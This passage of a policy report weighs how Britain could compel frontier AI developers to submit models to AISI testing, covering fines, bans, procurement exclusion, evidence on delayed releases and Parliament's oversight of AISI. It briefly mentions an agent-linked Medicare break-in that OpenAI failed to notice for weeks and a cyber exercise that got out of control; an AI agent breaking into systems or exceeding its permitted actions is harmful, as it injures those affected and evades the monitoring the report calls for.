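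### If an American developer refused a test

If Parliament made AISI testing compulsory and an American developer with a London subsidiary refused to hand over its next model, Britain could fine the company, stop buying from it, or ban the model.

A government can easily fine a foreign company but may struggle to collect the money. The parent company controls the model, and a local subsidiary does not normally have to pay its parent's debts. American courts also traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. In October 2025 Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its questions. The company's lawyer had already said it would not pay any penalty, and 4chan had sued Ofcom in an American court.

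OpenAI and Anthropic have much more to lose in Britain than 4chan does, but the size of the fine would depend on how Parliament wrote the law. If it adopted the cyber bill's higher maximum, the greater of £17 million and 4% of turnover, a developer with £20 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to £800 million. If the law counted only the British subsidiary's share of that turnover, say £300 million, 4% would be £12 million, so the £17 million limit would apply. A large developer might choose to pay that rather than delay a launch.

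A ban would not require the regulator to collect money. Developers can already block users by country, though some people would get round the block. The regulator would also have to stop cloud companies from supplying the model. Bans can work quickly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding age checks and giving users more control over their data. But those changes were fairly cheap, and other European regulators might soon have demanded them too. A developer might resist longer if Britain wanted to inspect an unreleased model.

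The government could also refuse to buy from a developer that declined testing. This might not need a new AI law, because ministers could probably make testing a condition of their contracts. They would need to apply this condition equally to all developers, since Britain has promised under international trade rules not to discriminate against American suppliers. They would also have to check software from other companies, because a department can use OpenAI's models inside a Microsoft product without dealing with OpenAI.

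The cyber bill could extend this approach beyond government departments. IT Pro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* reports that ministers proposed powers to make essential services add security measures, phase out a risky supplier or stop buying from it. Like the directions on Huawei, these powers would apply to customers in Britain, so they would not need enforcing in America. But ministers meant them for suppliers connected to hostile states. To use them against OpenAI, ministers would have to treat an American company as a national security risk.

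| Measure | Cost to the developer | Cost to Britain | Likely American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Small if based on the subsidiary, large if based on the group | Little at first, but the company might cut British jobs or investment | Complaints of discrimination, and perhaps tariffs |
| Ban on sale | British revenue and some prestige | Businesses and cyber defenders lose the model, while attackers abroad keep it | Probably the strongest, perhaps including limits on AISI's access to other models |
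| Exclusion from public contracts | Modest, unless other governments follow | Public services lose useful tools or pay to switch | Probably milder, because the American government also picks its suppliers on security grounds |

The last column is inference, because no American official is known to have said how Washington would respond to such a law. The best guide is the dispute over Britain's digital tax, which led to repeated tariff threats. The Trump administration also refuses to slow AI development for fear of handing the lead to China, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

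Switching suppliers could be expensive. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the public sector's dependence on a few American suppliers a "clear vulnerability" (Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT*). Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also sell or host other developers' models, so a dispute over one model could affect several suppliers.

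A testing requirement for new models seems the most usable of these measures. If a developer could not sell its next model in Britain until AISI had tested it, customers could keep using the current one, so ministers would not have to withdraw a product that hospitals or banks already relied on. The developer would lose sales each week it refused testing. The US government would probably still object, but it would be harder to call the rule discriminatory if it also applied to Chinese and European developers.

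### The case for and against compulsion

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that it is faster and gives testers deeper access. Anthropic let AISI test the first Mythos model in April 2026, while the EU was still negotiating despite having a law. Engineers may speak more openly to testers they trust than to a regulator whose questions must go through lawyers. Some in the industry also fear the economic cost of regulation. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness", Infosecurity Magazine reported.

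But AISI's good relations with developers did not protect its access in September, when the White House reportedly asked them to withhold new models. A law could also keep the existing agreements and set a minimum that every developer had to meet, while companies that trusted AISI could still offer more. Some might offer less than they do now once there was a legal minimum, but AISI would at least have that minimum to fall back on.

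Supporters of a statute say that companies can't be held accountable while they can refuse testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that a government answerable to Parliament must decide how much risk is acceptable. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told IT Pro that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" to examine companies' models and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

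The best objection is that a legal duty can be ineffective too. The EU has the power to demand a model but had not publicly used that power by December. Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security pointed out that compulsory incident reports will have little effect unless companies monitor their agents as they work. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare break-in for weeks, so it could not have reported it sooner. A testing law would need enough specialists to carry out the tests and a regulator willing to act on the results. These are good reasons to fund the law properly, but they don't show that Britain would do better without one.

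A third group doubts that a British law can work unless Britain has more economic weight or allies. Smith argues that Britain is "dependent on access to US and Chinese models" and risks getting them late. She cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. On this view, Britain should first build up its own industry. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted by The Week, thought Britain could gain leverage by developing open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres.

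The research also shows that stricter rules do not keep most models away, since 89% of releases reached the EU without a recorded delay. Britain had no law on frontier models, yet 7% of releases there were delayed, so other causes must explain at least some of the delays. However, the EU's larger market makes it harder for developers to leave than Britain is. Britain could reduce the risk of their leaving by accepting tests that meet EU requirements, so that they would not have to satisfy two sets of rules. The committee wanted ministers to seek international cooperation, but said this must not delay safeguards at home. That seems right, because a G20 agreement that depends on American consent may never include compulsory testing.

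Proposals also differ on who should hold the powers. The committee wants to keep AISI separate from the regulator, and Australia plans the same division. The regulator would have to defend any decision to block a model, and developers might be more open with testers who can't fine them. Lord Tarassenko's amendments instead moved towards giving AISI itself a legal footing.

A separate regulator may not preserve much of developers' trust in AISI, because they would know that AISI's findings could be used against them. Without its own technical staff, the regulator would also depend on AISI to explain every result. A compromise, based on the US National Transportation Safety Board, would give AISI a legal right to test models and let the regulator decide how to act on the results.

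### Who holds AISI to account

AISI also has to answer to Parliament. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI and work. AISI did not confirm the request until September, and then offered a date during the party conference recess, when the MPs would be away. In a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September, the committee's chair complained that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He gave de Zoete eight days to reply and sent a copy of the letter to Narayan.

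AISI wants developers to explain their failures promptly, so it should be able to meet a parliamentary committee for an hour within two months. It had a difficult summer, with GPT-6 Astra to test and a cyber exercise that had got out of control, but the exercise was itself a reason for MPs to want a meeting.

The delay does not show that AISI was hiding anything. De Zoete wrote to Byrne in September about the loss of access to Mythos 5.1, and the committee still praised the institute in November. But no statute sets out what AISI must tell Parliament, and ministers can change its name, its priorities or its place in government. AISI published its letter warning about AI's progress because Burnham asked it to, and a prime minister who disliked the letter might have preferred to keep it private.

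Scrutiny of AISI would matter more if Parliament gave the institute legal powers, because its findings could delay a valuable product. Developers would want a way to challenge a mistaken result, and MPs would need to know if AISI had been too lenient. The law could require a yearly report to Parliament listing the models AISI asked for, when it received them and which companies refused. A body like the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members see classified material, could review secret results. That committee investigated the government's handling of Huawei.

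### The four questions

1. Did the institute get the model? None of these proposals had given AISI a legal right to a model by early December 2026. The committee's bill would create a right of access for independent testers, but the government's clause probably would not provide one before release.
2. Could it publish what it found? AISI published its letter to Burnham at his request. The committee wanted the public to know who sets the limits on AI risk and on what evidence, but no law yet requires AISI to publish its results.
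3. Did the company change anything because of it? No developer is known to have changed a model or a release because of these proposals.
4. Did refusal or inaction cost the company anything? Not yet. A fine, a ban or the loss of public contracts could make refusal costly, but Britain would bear some of the cost too.
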